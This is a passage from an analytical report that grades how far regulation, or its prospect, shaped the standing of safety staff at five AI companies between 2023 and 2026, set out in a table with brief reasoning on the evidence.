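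Both cases can be largely right, since one concerns formal powers and the other concerns their use. The case against is stronger on the more important question of whether safety staff could change what a company did. But it relies on the public record, which would not include a request for more testing that was quietly made and granted, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger than the visible one.

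### A judgement by company and period

These grades estimate how much regulation, or the prospect of it, contributed to changes in safety staff's standing, in either direction:

| Company | Momentum, 2023–24 | Retreat, January 2025 to March 2026 | Renewed pressure, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weak: founders' beliefs came first | Moderate: it cited the political climate for its rewrite, along with competition | Weak: alarm about Mythos and its own accidents explain as much |
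| OpenAI | Moderate for formal roles, weak for decisions | Moderate for the board committee, weak for testing time | Weak to moderate: accidents mattered more |
| Google DeepMind | Weak to moderate: its framework came out days before the Seoul summit | Moderate: it added risks soon after EU duties began | Unclear: its responsible-AI staff moved closer to its lobbyists |
| Meta | None visible: it broke up a team as pressure grew | Moderate for documents and for reviews in Europe | Little evidence |
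| xAI | None visible | Moderate for documents, none visible for authority | Little evidence |

None of the grades is "strong". Anthropic's grade for the retreat period comes closest because the company itself named politics as a cause, though commercial pressure could explain the same rewrite. New evidence could change OpenAI's 2026 grade the most. If meeting minutes showed that its executives worried about the FTC or the AI Office before the August and September pauses, the grade of "weak to moderate" would be too low.
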